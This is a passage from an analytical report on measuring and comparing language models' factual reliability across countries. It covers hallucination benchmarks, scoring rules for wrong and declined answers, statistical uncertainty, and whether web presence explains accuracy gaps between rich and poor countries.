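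The main HALLUHARD test is harder. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. Outside programming, it mostly checks whether the sources a model cites support its claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. With search, models were better at finding real sources than at reporting their contents correctly. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking and search gave a faulty reference for 6% of its claims, but the cited source failed to support 52% of them. A chatbot might cite Nigeria's real survey report for a figure that isn't in it, which would be harder to notice than a made-up report.

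### Two models with similar knowledge

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, show how much a tendency to decline can matter. They asked 25 models for short overviews of subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, each to include three specified facts. Software first sorted the responses into those that described the right subject, those that declined and those that were hallucinations. Two small models described the right subject equally often:

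| Model | Described the right subject | Declined | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% |

Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often because it attempted nearly every question. The models' knowledge may have differed slightly, since Llama might have been able to describe a few of the subjects it declined. The software also makes mistakes, and agrees with human judges on about 79% of responses at this stage. Neither problem is likely to explain a 29-point gap.

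Llama also did well to decline where it did. When it answered, it failed to describe the right subject 44% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemma. But its answers were still unreliable. Even when the two models described the right subject, about half of the three specified facts were wrong or missing.

Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the models in which Huang and colleagues found many confident errors. The two results are compatible, because Robertson and colleagues allowed a free response, while Huang and colleagues asked only for a name. So how often a model declines seems to depend on the form of the question as well as on the model.

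A model can also decline too often. GPT-5-mini declined half of Robertson and colleagues' questions, and GPT-5 declined 10%. On the questions they attempted, the two hallucinated at nearly the same rate, about 8%. A GPT-5-mini user would therefore have missed many answers that GPT-5 could give with no more risk of error per answer. If a model declines mostly on obscure subjects, this will mainly hurt people who ask about places with little online coverage.

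### Saying less about obscure subjects

In *Beyond Questions*, one of the strongest models made more false statements about popular subjects than about obscure ones, the opposite of what one might expect. The study asked three models to list everything they knew about each of 600 subjects, 200 from each of three popularity bands. Precision here is the share of a model's statements that the reference documents support, and recall is the share of the facts in those documents that the model mentions.

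| Model | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| | Recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| | Recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| | Recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

GPT-5.4 was most precise about the least popular subjects, while DeepSeek V3.2 was least precise about them. Both models' answers included a smaller share of the facts about these subjects than about the most popular ones, so GPT-5.4's higher precision does not mean it had better knowledge of the least popular subjects.

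A model can raise its precision by leaving out the statements it is least sure of. Suppose a model could make 10 statements about a town that are each 90% likely to be true, and another 20 that are each 50% likely. If it makes only the first 10, about nine will be true, for a precision of 90%. If it makes all 30, about 19 will be true, for a precision of 63%. The longer list contains more than twice as many true statements, but also about 11 false ones instead of one.

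*Beyond Questions* found a trade-off between precision and recall when it varied the number of facts requested in its prompt. The standard prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for a popular subject and 5 to 10 for an obscure one. A prompt that suggested only 5 to 10 facts for a popular subject and one for an obscure subject raised DeepSeek V3.2's precision from 34% to 56% but lowered its recall from 27% to 20%. GPT-5.4's precision rose from 55% to 66%, and its recall fell from 26% to 21%.

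The gain in precision does not necessarily mean fewer outright errors, because a statement counts against precision whether the documents contradict it or just don't settle it. DeepSeek's shorter lists had far fewer unsettled statements, but the share of statements that the documents contradicted rose from 7% to 11%. Some of the difference between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek on obscure subjects may also come from true statements that the documents did not cover.

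The prompt may also have helped GPT-5.4 by asking for fewer facts about obscure subjects. But DeepSeek had the same prompt and became less precise, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 was probably better at leaving out what it did not know. Somebody asking it about a little-known place would have received a less complete list than for a famous one, but no less trustworthy. DeepSeek's list would have been both less complete and less trustworthy.

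Even the least popular subjects in this test had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten or more Wikidata statements. Many villages and local institutions have neither. GPT-5.4 may guess about them more often than it did in this test, particularly if Fan and colleagues are right that models guess most when they have seen only a little about a subject.

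## How to measure a reliability gap between populations

A reliability gap is the difference in factual reliability between two groups of places or people. Its measured size depends heavily on the tester's choices, such as whether "I don't know" counts as an error. A test with few questions per country can also show a large gap where none exists. Even a real gap between rich and poor countries does not prove that differences in web presence caused it.

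### Choosing the groups

A tester first decides whether to vary the country in the question, which shows which places the errors are about, or something about the user, such as their language, which shows who receives the errors. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a geography benchmark, translates one set of questions into 17 languages, so differences in question difficulty can't explain a reliability gap between languages. But the instructions stay in English, so the test doesn't fully reproduce what an Urdu speaker would experience.

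The next step is to sort countries into groups. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models for 11 statistics about each of roughly 200 countries, and grouped the countries by the World Bank's seven regions and four income levels. The World Bank's North America has only three members (the United States, Canada and Bermuda), so poor answers about one country can shift the region's average a lot. Broad groups can hide large differences between their members.

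To study web presence, it is better to group countries by a direct measure of it than by income. Testers should also choose the groups before seeing any scores, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one with a big gap.

### Asking the same question about every country

If a test covers French wine regions and Chadian fertility rates, the scores may differ only because fertility rates are harder. Asking the same question about every country removes this problem.

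The same question can be easier to answer for one country than for another. Almost everyone in rich countries has electricity, so a model asked what share of people have it can answer "100%" for Denmark without any information specific to Denmark. For Chad it needs the actual figure. A tester can check for this by comparing the model's score with that of a simple guess, such as the regional average.

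Small details of the prompt can also change the measured gap. Every WorldBench prompt included a sample question and answer about Switzerland. When Moayeri and colleagues used Mali instead, the difference in average error between low-income and high-income countries fell from 0.155 to 0.067, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran this check only on open models. The Mali example may have given the models a hint about typical figures for poorer countries. Researchers should therefore measure the gap using several different examples.

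Using identical questions also limits a test to facts that somebody collects for every country, which rules out most local law and news. If the questions have to differ, each country should at least get the same mix of easy and hard ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 28% on Nigeria in the 100-question NaijaFacts test but 36% in the version covering all 54 African countries. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the rise to the second version's easier questions on culture and politics. To keep countries comparable, they gave each one the same mix of subjects and answer types. *MultiGlobeQA* instead adjusts the scores afterwards, by calculating each income group's accuracy on each type of question and then averaging those accuracies with the same weights for every group.

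### Deciding what counts as true

Reference data tend to be weakest for the countries where models may make the most errors. A country with little money for statistics runs fewer surveys and publishes less, so there is less data both for training models and for checking their answers. The only Nigerian census results in NaijaFacts, for example, date from 2006.

Official sources also disagree. World Bank figures and national survey reports give different fertility rates for some countries, so a model could repeat a government's figure and still be marked wrong. Afolabi and colleagues used one source for each statistic throughout their 54-country test. This makes the marking consistent, but a source may still be less accurate for some countries than for others.

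Missing data can also distort the comparison. Afolabi and colleagues dropped questions whose answers were missing or ambiguous, which left 118 questions about Chad and 125 about Kenya. The losses can be much larger. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) used 18 indicators, one of which covers 198 countries and another only 16. Two indicators on computer security cover about 36 countries, most of them European. If the missing facts are also the ones models know least about, leaving them out makes models look more accurate about poorly documented countries than they are.

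The year of the reference value also affects the measured error. Moayeri and colleagues averaged each statistic over three years to include more countries. Using a single year would have changed the reference values by 5.6% on average, and by about 10% for the share of women in parliament. An error of that size may just mean that the model gave a figure from another year. Naming the year in the question avoids this ambiguity, and they found similar gaps when they did so.

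### Scoring numerical answers

For numbers, a test can measure how far off an answer is. WorldBench uses absolute relative error:

absolute relative error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the reference value. If the reference value is 50, answers of 40 and 62.5 both have an error of 0.2. For positive numbers the error is between 0 and 1, and an answer ten times too high or ten times too low has an error of 0.9. Dividing by the reference value alone would give the tenfold overestimate an error of 9, and a few answers like that would dominate the average.

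The same absolute difference produces a larger error score when the true value is small. Suppose a country has 5 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and the model answers 8. The error is 0.375. If the true figure is 500 and the model answers 530, the error is only 0.057, although the answer is off by ten times as many deaths. The formula therefore penalizes mistakes about rich countries more heavily on maternal mortality, where their figures are low, and mistakes about poor countries more heavily on statistics such as the number of patents, where theirs are low.

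Another option is to accept any answer close enough to the truth. Hung accepted answers within 10% of the reference value and found, against the usual pattern, that models were more accurate about the Global South. This threshold allows the same percentage error for every country, and it is very strict for small counts, since only 5 is within 10% of 5. Hung suggests that it favours countries with small values, because 40 publications passes when the truth is 44, while 12,000 fails when the truth is 15,000. But the first answer is 9% off and the second is 20% off.

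Small values could still help if they are easy to guess. Most countries have probably passed no AI laws in a given year, and a model can get those questions right by always answering zero. Hung's other explanation, that the Global North had more of the hardest questions, is more convincing. Models got almost every question about AI computing power wrong, and the dataset has those figures mainly for a few rich countries.

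### Scoring wrong answers and declined ones

Tests also differ in how they treat a model that declines to answer. Afolabi and colleagues count this as a wrong answer, whereas Moayeri and colleagues exclude every response without a usable number, about 11% of the total. If a model declines more often on questions about poor countries, these two rules can produce quite different gaps from the same responses.

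Suppose we ask a model 100 questions about each of two invented countries, Verda and Tolma, and it gets 50 right for each. Of the remaining 50, it gets 20 wrong and declines 30 for Verda, but gets 45 wrong and declines 5 for Tolma. The last column of the table shows a more cautious model on the Tolma questions, with 20 right, 5 wrong and 75 declined.

| Measure | Tolma | Verda | Tolma, cautious model |
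|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right, out of all questions | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong, out of all questions | 45% | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 40% | 6% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 53% | 71% | 80% |
| Right or declined, out of all questions | 55% | 80% | 95% |
| Right minus wrong | +5 | +30 | +15 |
| Right minus nine times wrong | −355 | −130 | −25 |

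The original model is equally accurate about Verda and Tolma, but it is less reliable about Tolma by every other measure. People asking about Tolma get more than twice as many false answers as people asking about Verda.

"Hallucination rate" can mean different things. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the third row, the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not get right. By that definition, GPT-5 had a rate of 81% with 39% accuracy, so about half of all its responses were wrong, not 81%.

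The cautious model shows how easily a model can score well on some measures by declining to answer. Its accuracy on attempted questions is higher for Tolma than the original model's is for Verda, yet it answers only a quarter of the questions. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a study of fact-checking, addresses this by reporting accuracy on attempted questions alongside the share of claims on which a model gave a definite verdict. It also reports the share of claims that a model either judged correctly or declined to judge, but a model could score 100% on that measure by declining everything.

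Subtracting points for errors puts both kinds of failure into one score. Jackson and colleagues subtract one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues give a general formula for the penalty, t/(1 − t), where t is how confident a model should be before it answers. The penalty is 9 points at t = 0.9 and 1 point at t = 0.5. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for declining.

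A penalty also has to suit the use, and no single penalty suits both a pub quiz and a question about drug doses. With a penalty of 9, all three columns of the table have scores below zero, so a model that declined every question would come first. Even with a penalty of 1, such a model would have placed fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Testers should therefore publish how many questions were answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined for each group, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

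Testers should also tell models how they will score the answers. Jackson and colleagues told models that declining was better than answering wrongly. The NaijaFacts prompt instructed models to give only the answer, which probably made them less likely to say "I don't know".

### Turning group scores into a gap

Three statistics are common for comparing groups. In NaijaFacts, average accuracy in English was 50.2% for the United States, 49.2% for the United Kingdom and 20.1% for Nigeria, which gives:

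- **Largest difference between group means** = highest mean − lowest mean = 50.2 − 20.1 = 30.1 percentage points. The same formula works for average errors.
- **Ratio of error rates** = error rate of the worst group / error rate of the best group = 79.9 / 49.8 = 1.6. The errors here include declined questions.
- **Worst-group accuracy** = lowest accuracy of any group = 20.1%.

The difference in accuracy and the ratio of error rates can give opposite impressions. If a model is 98% accurate about one country and 96% about another, the difference is only 2 points, but the error rate is twice as high for the second country. At 50% and 40%, the difference is 10 points, but the error rate is only 1.2 times as high. Both measures can also improve just because the model got worse at questions about the United States. Worst-group accuracy would not improve in that case, but it doesn't measure how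 accurate the model is for other groups.

The gap between the best and worst groups is misleading when there are many groups and few questions about each. Suppose a model is 50% accurate about each of 50 countries, and a test asks 20 questions about each. By luck alone, the model would probably score about 75% on its best country and about 25% on its worst, an apparent gap of 50 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed with proofs and simulations that the usual gap statistics all tend to be too high for this reason. They recommend using the variance of the group scores, which measures how spread out they are, and subtracting the part due to chance:

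corrected variance = observed variance − average of the groups' squared standard errors

A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score. In the example with 50 countries, the observed variance and the average squared standard error would both be about 0.0125, so the corrected variance would be close to zero. The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues tested a model that predicts people's incomes, and the uncorrected statistic showed a clear gap between racial groups in how often the model identified high earners. After correction, the results were consistent with no gap.

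### Checking against random groups

A simpler check is to compare the real regions with random groups of countries. Moayeri and colleagues took each model's error for every country, assigned the countries to seven groups at random, and calculated the largest difference between the groups' average errors. They did this ten times and averaged the results. If the real regions had differed no more than the random groups, there would have been no reason to think region mattered. For nearly all models, the gap between the real regions was much larger.

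The random groups should be the same sizes as the real ones. The average for a three-country group such as North America varies much more by chance than the average for a group of 30, so seven equal groups would make the gap expected by chance look too small. It is also better to shuffle thousands of times and count how often the random gap is at least as large as the real one. If that happens in only 3 of 10,000 shuffles, chance is a poor explanation for the real gap.

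Passing the check shows that the grouping is related to accuracy, but not why. Regions differ in income, language and the quality of their statistics as well as in web presence, so a gap caused by any of these would pass the check.

### How many questions are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty in an accuracy score. With accuracy p on n questions:

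standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

If a model correctly answers half of 20 questions about a country, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 72%, or about 22 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points either way would take about 385 questions per country. When two countries have 20 questions each, the interval for the difference in accuracy between them is about 31 points either way.

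Even with 125 questions per country, a test can't reliably rank countries whose scores are close. In Afolabi and colleagues' 54-country test, Claude Opus 5 scored 45.6% on Ghana and 36.0% on Nigeria. The 9.6-point difference has an uncertainty of about 12 points either way, so the model may be no better on Ghana than on Nigeria.

The formula fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, which may well happen for countries it knows little about. If a model gets 0 out of 20, the standard error is zero, which would mean its accuracy is known to be exactly 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0% to about 16%. In the paper's simulations, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and did worse with fewer.

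Related questions add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. A model that has learned one table may get every question based on it right, which matters for NaijaFacts because most of its Nigerian answers come from one report. Translating questions doesn't add much information either. Miller examined a maths test that asks 250 questions in ten languages, and found that treating the 2,500 items as unrelated made the standard error nearly half what it should have been. The same mistake on a reading test with several questions per passage gave a third of the correct value. The remedy is to calculate the standard error by cluster, treating each passage or survey report as a unit.

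Asking the same questions about both countries can make the estimated gap somewhat more precise. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, and the same method works for two countries. If questions that are hard to answer about Ghana also tend to be hard to answer about Nigeria, much of the random variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the uncertainty in the gap for 20 shared questions falls from about 31 points to 22.

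### Pooling and mixed-effects models

When each country has few questions, a tester could combine countries into a region, but that hides the differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each country's score towards the regional average, and moves it further if the country has fewer questions.

Suppose the regional average is 40% and gets as much weight as 20 questions. A country with 6 right out of 8 scored 75%, but its pooled estimate is (8 + 6)/(20 + 8), or 50%. A country with 150 right out of 200 also scored 75%, but its pooled estimate is about 72%. In practice, software estimates the weight from how much the countries vary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the same idea to combine results from different test questions.

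Poorly documented countries often have the fewest usable questions, so pooling moves their scores furthest towards the average. If a model is much less accurate about one of these countries, pooling will make the gap look smaller. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts too.

A mixed-effects model adds partial pooling to a regression, which estimates how several factors relate to accuracy at the same time. Suppose a test asks 100 questions about each of three low-income countries. The 300 answers provide strong evidence about those three countries but much weaker evidence about low-income countries in general. An ordinary regression would treat them as 300 separate pieces of evidence. A mixed-effects model gives each country its own adjustment up or down, so one unusual country has less influence on the estimate for its group.

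Hung used a model of this kind to estimate how region, AI model, year and subject affected the chance of a wrong number. But it adjusted for broad subjects, not for each indicator. One subject, AI adoption, combines an index covering 198 countries with a business survey covering 34. If questions about one are harder than questions about the other, the difference could still look like a difference between regions. Adjusting for each indicator would fix this.

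### Testing whether web presence is the cause

Researchers often infer that training data caused a gap without measuring the data. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about French regions, found that three model families ranked the regions in a similar order, and attributed the similarity to how well the training data cover each region. But the rankings would also be similar if the questions about some regions were harder. Moayeri and colleagues compared errors with national statistics such as population and GDP, but not with the amount of web text, and they left the cause open.

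Afolabi and colleagues argue the opposite, that online prominence can't explain the 30-point gap with Nigeria, because the models score almost the same on the United States and the less prominent United Kingdom. The similar scores are weak evidence, because the United States and the United Kingdom both have a great deal of web text. In the experiments on repetition, recall rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so extra coverage may barely change scores on the United States but greatly improve those on Nigeria.

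A better test would start by measuring web presence for each fact. The tester would count documents that give the country, the statistic and the correct value together, much as Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention two names. This is possible for models whose training text is public. For other models, Common Crawl could be a rough substitute.

The tester could then fit a mixed-effects model such as:

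log-odds of a correct answer = question adjustment + country adjustment + β₁ × log(web presence) + β₂ × log(income) + β₃ × language + β₄ × log(true value)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Each β shows how strongly one factor is related to accuracy with the others held constant. The question adjustment accounts for difficulty, and "language" could record whether a country publishes its statistics in English. The last term accounts for the size of the true value, although zeros need separate treatment. If β₁ stays clearly positive with all these terms included, web presence becomes a much more plausible cause.

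Income and web presence often rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Countries where they diverge, such as Qatar and Ukraine, help with this, but comparing facts within one country is better. Nigeria's population appears on many more pages than its rarer health statistics do, while the country's income is the same for both. If models do better on the widely repeated facts, after adjusting for how hard each question is in other countries, income can't explain the difference.

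The test needs plenty of countries and more than one question format. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) compared models' knowledge of regional words with the amount of digital text from each country and with how far its vocabulary differs from Spain's. The amount of text predicted models' knowledge better on yes-or-no questions, but the difference in vocabulary predicted it better on multiple-choice questions. With only 21 countries, one or two unusual ones could have affected either result.

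A regression can adjust only for what the tester has measured. Places with more web text may also have clearer statistics or more consistent spelling of names, and either could help a model. An experiment avoids this problem by changing the text itself. Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents and retrained a model, though they studied trivia, not countries. To apply this method to countries, a tester could train two otherwise identical models, one of them with extra documents that state a random selection of Nigerian statistics, and see whether that model does better on those statistics than on the rest.

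## What country-by-country tests have found

When researchers ask models for the same statistics about many countries, the answers are usually less accurate for poorer countries. Tests of models from 2023 and from 2026 both show this pattern. Some tests have found the reverse, including one in which four models were more accurate about Africa than about Europe. No country-level test has yet measured web presence well enough to show that it causes the gap.

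### WorldBench

Moayeri and colleagues asked each of 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the 2,225 questions in WorldBench. Fifteen of them were small open models with 2.7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions covered 11 statistics, including population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person.

The models were unreliable about rich countries, though less so than about poor ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean error was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. It was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. If the true figure is 100, an error of 0.316 corresponds to an answer of about 68 or 146, and 0.461 to about 54 or 186.

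Every model had a gap in error of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and 90% of the models had their highest error on low-income countries. The 15 countries with the lowest average errors were all high-income, and 13 of them were European. The 15 with the highest errors were all low-income, and some had nearly three times the error of the countries with the lowest. The regional gaps were largest for carbon dioxide emissions, renewable energy and unemployment.

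The gap is even wider for the median error, the middle value when errors are sorted by size. The table covers 19 of the models because Moayeri and colleagues left GPT-4 out of this check to save money.

| Group of countries | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.325 | 0.190 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.331 | 0.227 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.390 | 0.326 |
| South Asia | 0.425 | 0.363 |
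| Middle East and North Africa | 0.429 | 0.373 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 0.439 | 0.394 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| High income | 0.356 | 0.250 |
| Upper middle income | 0.393 | 0.326 |
| Lower middle income | 0.444 | 0.405 |
| Low income | 0.497 | 0.498 |

The median error for Sub-Saharan Africa was 2.4 times that for North America, while the mean error was 1.5 times as high. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference between these ratios to a few outliers, such as Bermuda and Greenland, that raise the mean errors of their regions. Both places are rich but have fewer than 70,000 people, so wealth evidently doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Small places might also explain why errors for East Asia and Pacific were almost as high as those for Sub-Saharan Africa, since the region includes many Pacific island states as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia.

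These error figures exclude the 11% of responses without a usable number, and Moayeri and colleagues did not report how many of those came from each region. If the models declined more often on questions about poor countries, people asking about those countries were worse off than the figures suggest.

#### Wealth, population and error

Error tended to be lower in countries with higher GDP per worker. The correlation was −0.40, the strongest of the 11 statistics. The correlation with total GDP, the size of a country's economy, was only −0.19. Total GDP is a poor measure of how rich people are, since India has a far larger economy than Luxembourg but a much lower income per person. Population was hardly related to error, with a correlation of −0.14.

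All these correlations probably understate the real relationships. Moayeri and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each model and statistic, then averaged the results. Each correlation used one question per country, so lucky and unlucky guesses weakened it. A correlation with each country's average error over all 11 statistics would have been less noisy.

Moayeri and colleagues suspected that the availability of training data plays a large role, but they did not establish the cause. The World Bank publishes these figures for every country, and the models had probably trained on them, which complicates that explanation. Some answers named the World Bank as their source, but the mean error in 650 such answers was 0.465, so the citations were no sign of accuracy. Web presence could still be the cause, because small models need to see a fact many times to learn it, and news sites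 and encyclopedias probably repeat Germany's unemployment rate far more often than Chad's.

Asking a model the same question several times sometimes exposes a bad answer. When Moayeri and colleagues asked each question five times, a model's errors tended to be largest for the countries where its answers varied most. The correlation was 0.75 for population, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for most statistics and about zero for GDP per worker, so a model that gives the same answer five times may still be wrong.

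### A test in which Africa came out ahead of Europe

In June 2026, Hung published a much larger test with the opposite result. It drew on the Global AI Dataset (GAID), Hung's collection of national statistics about AI, such as how many AI patents a country's inventors published. Hung took 2,990 values from 2010 to 2023, wrote a question about each in three different wordings, and put every version to four open models, which produced 35,880 answers.

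The models almost always gave a number and refused less than 0.1% of the questions. Only 27.4% of the answers were within 10% of the true value. The share was 35.1% for Africa, 30.2% for the Americas, 28.1% for Asia, 24.4% for Europe and 23.5% for Oceania. Refusals were too rare to explain the differences between regions.

All four models were more accurate about the Global South:

| Model | Developer's base | Global North | Global South |
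|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 29.7% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | China | 25.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 11.0% | 15.9% |

In Hung's mixed-effects model, the odds of a wrong number were still about half as high for an African country as for a European one.

#### Whether small numbers explain it

Hung's first explanation is that the 10% rule favours countries with small values. The rule is actually strict for small counts, but zeros are easy to guess. Suppose ten poor countries have AI patent counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. A model that always answers "zero" gets six of them right without any information about the countries. If ten rich countries have counts spread between 30 and 9,000, no single answer will be right for more than one or two of them.

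How much this mattered is unclear because Hung does not report what a model would score by always answering zero. Questions about AI laws, where zeros are probably most common, can't explain much of the result. Together with questions about whether a country had a national AI strategy, they made up at most about 6% of the test. The models got 42% of these questions right, which is only about a tenth of all their correct answers. If zeros produced most of Africa's lead, they would have to come mainly from questions about patent and publication counts.

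Hung's other explanation, that the Global North had more of the hardest questions, accounts for little of the gap. The models correctly answered 1.8% of the questions about the computing power and size of AI models, but these questions covered only 114 of the 2,990 values. Even if all 114 concerned the Global North, removing them would raise its average accuracy only from about 21% to 23%. Accuracy for the Global South was 32%, so the gap would shrink from roughly 11 points to 9.

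Other hard questions may have mattered more, such as those from business surveys, which mostly cover European countries. A typical one is what share of companies had a computer security breach in a given year, a figure few web pages would mention. Hung does not report accuracy for each indicator within each continent, so the survey questions could explain much or very little of the remaining gap.

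The models may really have been more accurate on some of these statistics for African countries, but the test doesn't show that they are more accurate about Africa in general. A more informative test would compare continents on a single indicator that covers nearly every country, such as the World Bank's index of digital government.

### A small model that often declined

Hung's *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (February 2026) measured something different from the June study. Hung asked Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, for eight statistics about AI in each of 213 countries and territories, 1,704 questions in all. Only 11.4% of the responses gave a number, while 44.0% contained a statement that the model had no data. Nearly all the rest discussed the subject in general terms without answering the question.

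Ten of the 30 countries with the most refusals were in Sub-Saharan Africa, and eight were in Latin America and the Caribbean. Hung reads this as evidence that the model's knowledge favours the Global North, but the evidence is weak. Sub-Saharan Africa has nearly a quarter of the world's countries, so it is only modestly overrepresented with a third of the list. The list also includes Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus and Latvia, none of which is poor.

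The 20 countries for which the model most often gave a number were just as mixed, including Australia, Spain and Austria but also Laos, Madagascar and Angola. Angola was on both lists, which is possible because a model can answer some questions about a country and decline others. Each country had only eight questions, so a single response changes its rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Hung did not check whether any of the numbers were correct, so the audit does not measure accuracy. The questions were also about figures from 2025, after the model's training, so the model was usually right to decline. Countries for which it often declined may have been better served than those for which it often gave numbers.

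The two studies by Hung suggest that reliability gaps can take different forms in different models. Llama-3 8B often gave no answer, while the larger models in the June study almost always gave a number, usually a wrong one. The questions and their wording also differed between the studies, so model size may not explain the difference.

### Lists and trivia by continent

Other tests compare continents using questions that differ from place to place. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models for lists of facts from Wikipedia tables, such as the nominees for an award or the holders of an office. They scored each list for missing and false items. The models generally did best on South America, North America and Europe, and worst on Africa and Asia. This held across model families and sizes.

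For most models, South America scored higher than every continent except North America, whose questions are nearly all about the United States. This is surprising if income or English-language coverage determines accuracy. The Asian questions are mostly about India, China, Indonesia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and the last two are much richer than Brazil, the subject of most of the South American questions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that they asked every question in English, although local facts are often better recorded in local languages. But this should have lowered scores for Brazil, where people write mainly in Portuguese, as well as for Japan.

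The sample may be part of the reason. South America has only about 180 questions, 120 of them about Brazil. Africa has about 285, including 240 about Egypt or South Africa and three about Nigeria. The results therefore describe a few countries, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not match the questions for difficulty. If the Brazilian tables covered more famous people or events, that alone would raise South America's score.

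In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), two small models also did better on trivia questions about Africa than on those about Europe. Velvet-14B answered 66% of the African questions and 59% of the European ones correctly, and Apertus-8B answered 68% and 59%. The test had 341 African questions and 4,288 European ones, so these differences are too large to be due to chance. However, the African questions may be easier, because quiz writers are likely to choose the continent's best-known rivers, leaders and capitals, while the much larger European set has room for obscure questions. Claude Opus 5's near-perfect scores on African culture and politics also suggest that models know the continent's famous facts well.

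### Whether newer models still have the gap

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from Afolabi and colleagues, who asked matching questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the three strongest models they tested (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored between 66% and 79% on the United Kingdom and the United States but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria. Newer models exist, but the results show no sign that the gap was about to close.

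The gap between Nigeria and the two richer countries was wider for the three strongest models, at 37 percentage points or more. The other five models averaged 15% on Nigeria, and the published averages imply that they scored between 32% and 40% on the richer countries, a gap of 17 to 25 points. The strongest models scored about twice as high as the others on all three countries, but doubling a low score adds far fewer points, so people asking about the United States gained much more from the better models than people asking about Nigeria.

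The Nigerian scores would be even lower without some easy questions. Eleven of the 100 questions are about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for. Across all models and languages, accuracy was 59.8% on these and 8.6% on the questions from Nigeria's 2024 health survey.

Some of the gap could come from questions that are easier for rich countries. Eight of the British answers and nine of the American ones come from an international database on water and sanitation. As with access to electricity, a model can do well on these by guessing close to 100% for a rich country. Even if the models got all of these right for the richer countries and all wrong for Nigeria, that would explain only eight or nine points of the 30-point average gap. Other health questions may have the same problem, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

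The gap does not seem to depend on where a developer is based. American developers' models did not consistently score higher on the United States than on the United Kingdom, as would be expected if they had learned more about their developers' own country. One scored 1 point higher on the United States, one 7 points higher and one 8 points lower. The American models beat the French and Chinese ones on all three countries, not only Nigeria. Hung's June study also found similar gaps in Western and Chinese models, though in the opposite direction.

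On the geography questions in *MultiGlobeQA*, all four models tested, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash, were more accurate about high-income regions when they answered from memory. The difference ranged from 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points after adjustment for question type. That is far smaller than the gap with Nigeria, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the subject of the questions.

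### Income, region and web presence

Tests with matched questions generally find that models are less accurate about poor countries than about rich ones. WorldBench found this for 2023 models across countries worldwide, NaijaFacts found it for 2026 models on one African country, and MultiGlobeQA found a small gap in the same direction. The tests in which models were more accurate about Africa than about Europe did not use the same questions for both continents. Those results may still be right, but differences between the questions could have produced them.

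Income predicts accuracy less well within a continent. When Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, accuracy ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. The model averaged 38% on seven of the continent's richest countries per person (Seychelles, Mauritius, Gabon, Botswana, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and South Africa), slightly below its average of 40% for all of Africa. It scored 29% on Seychelles and 54% on Uganda, which is far poorer.

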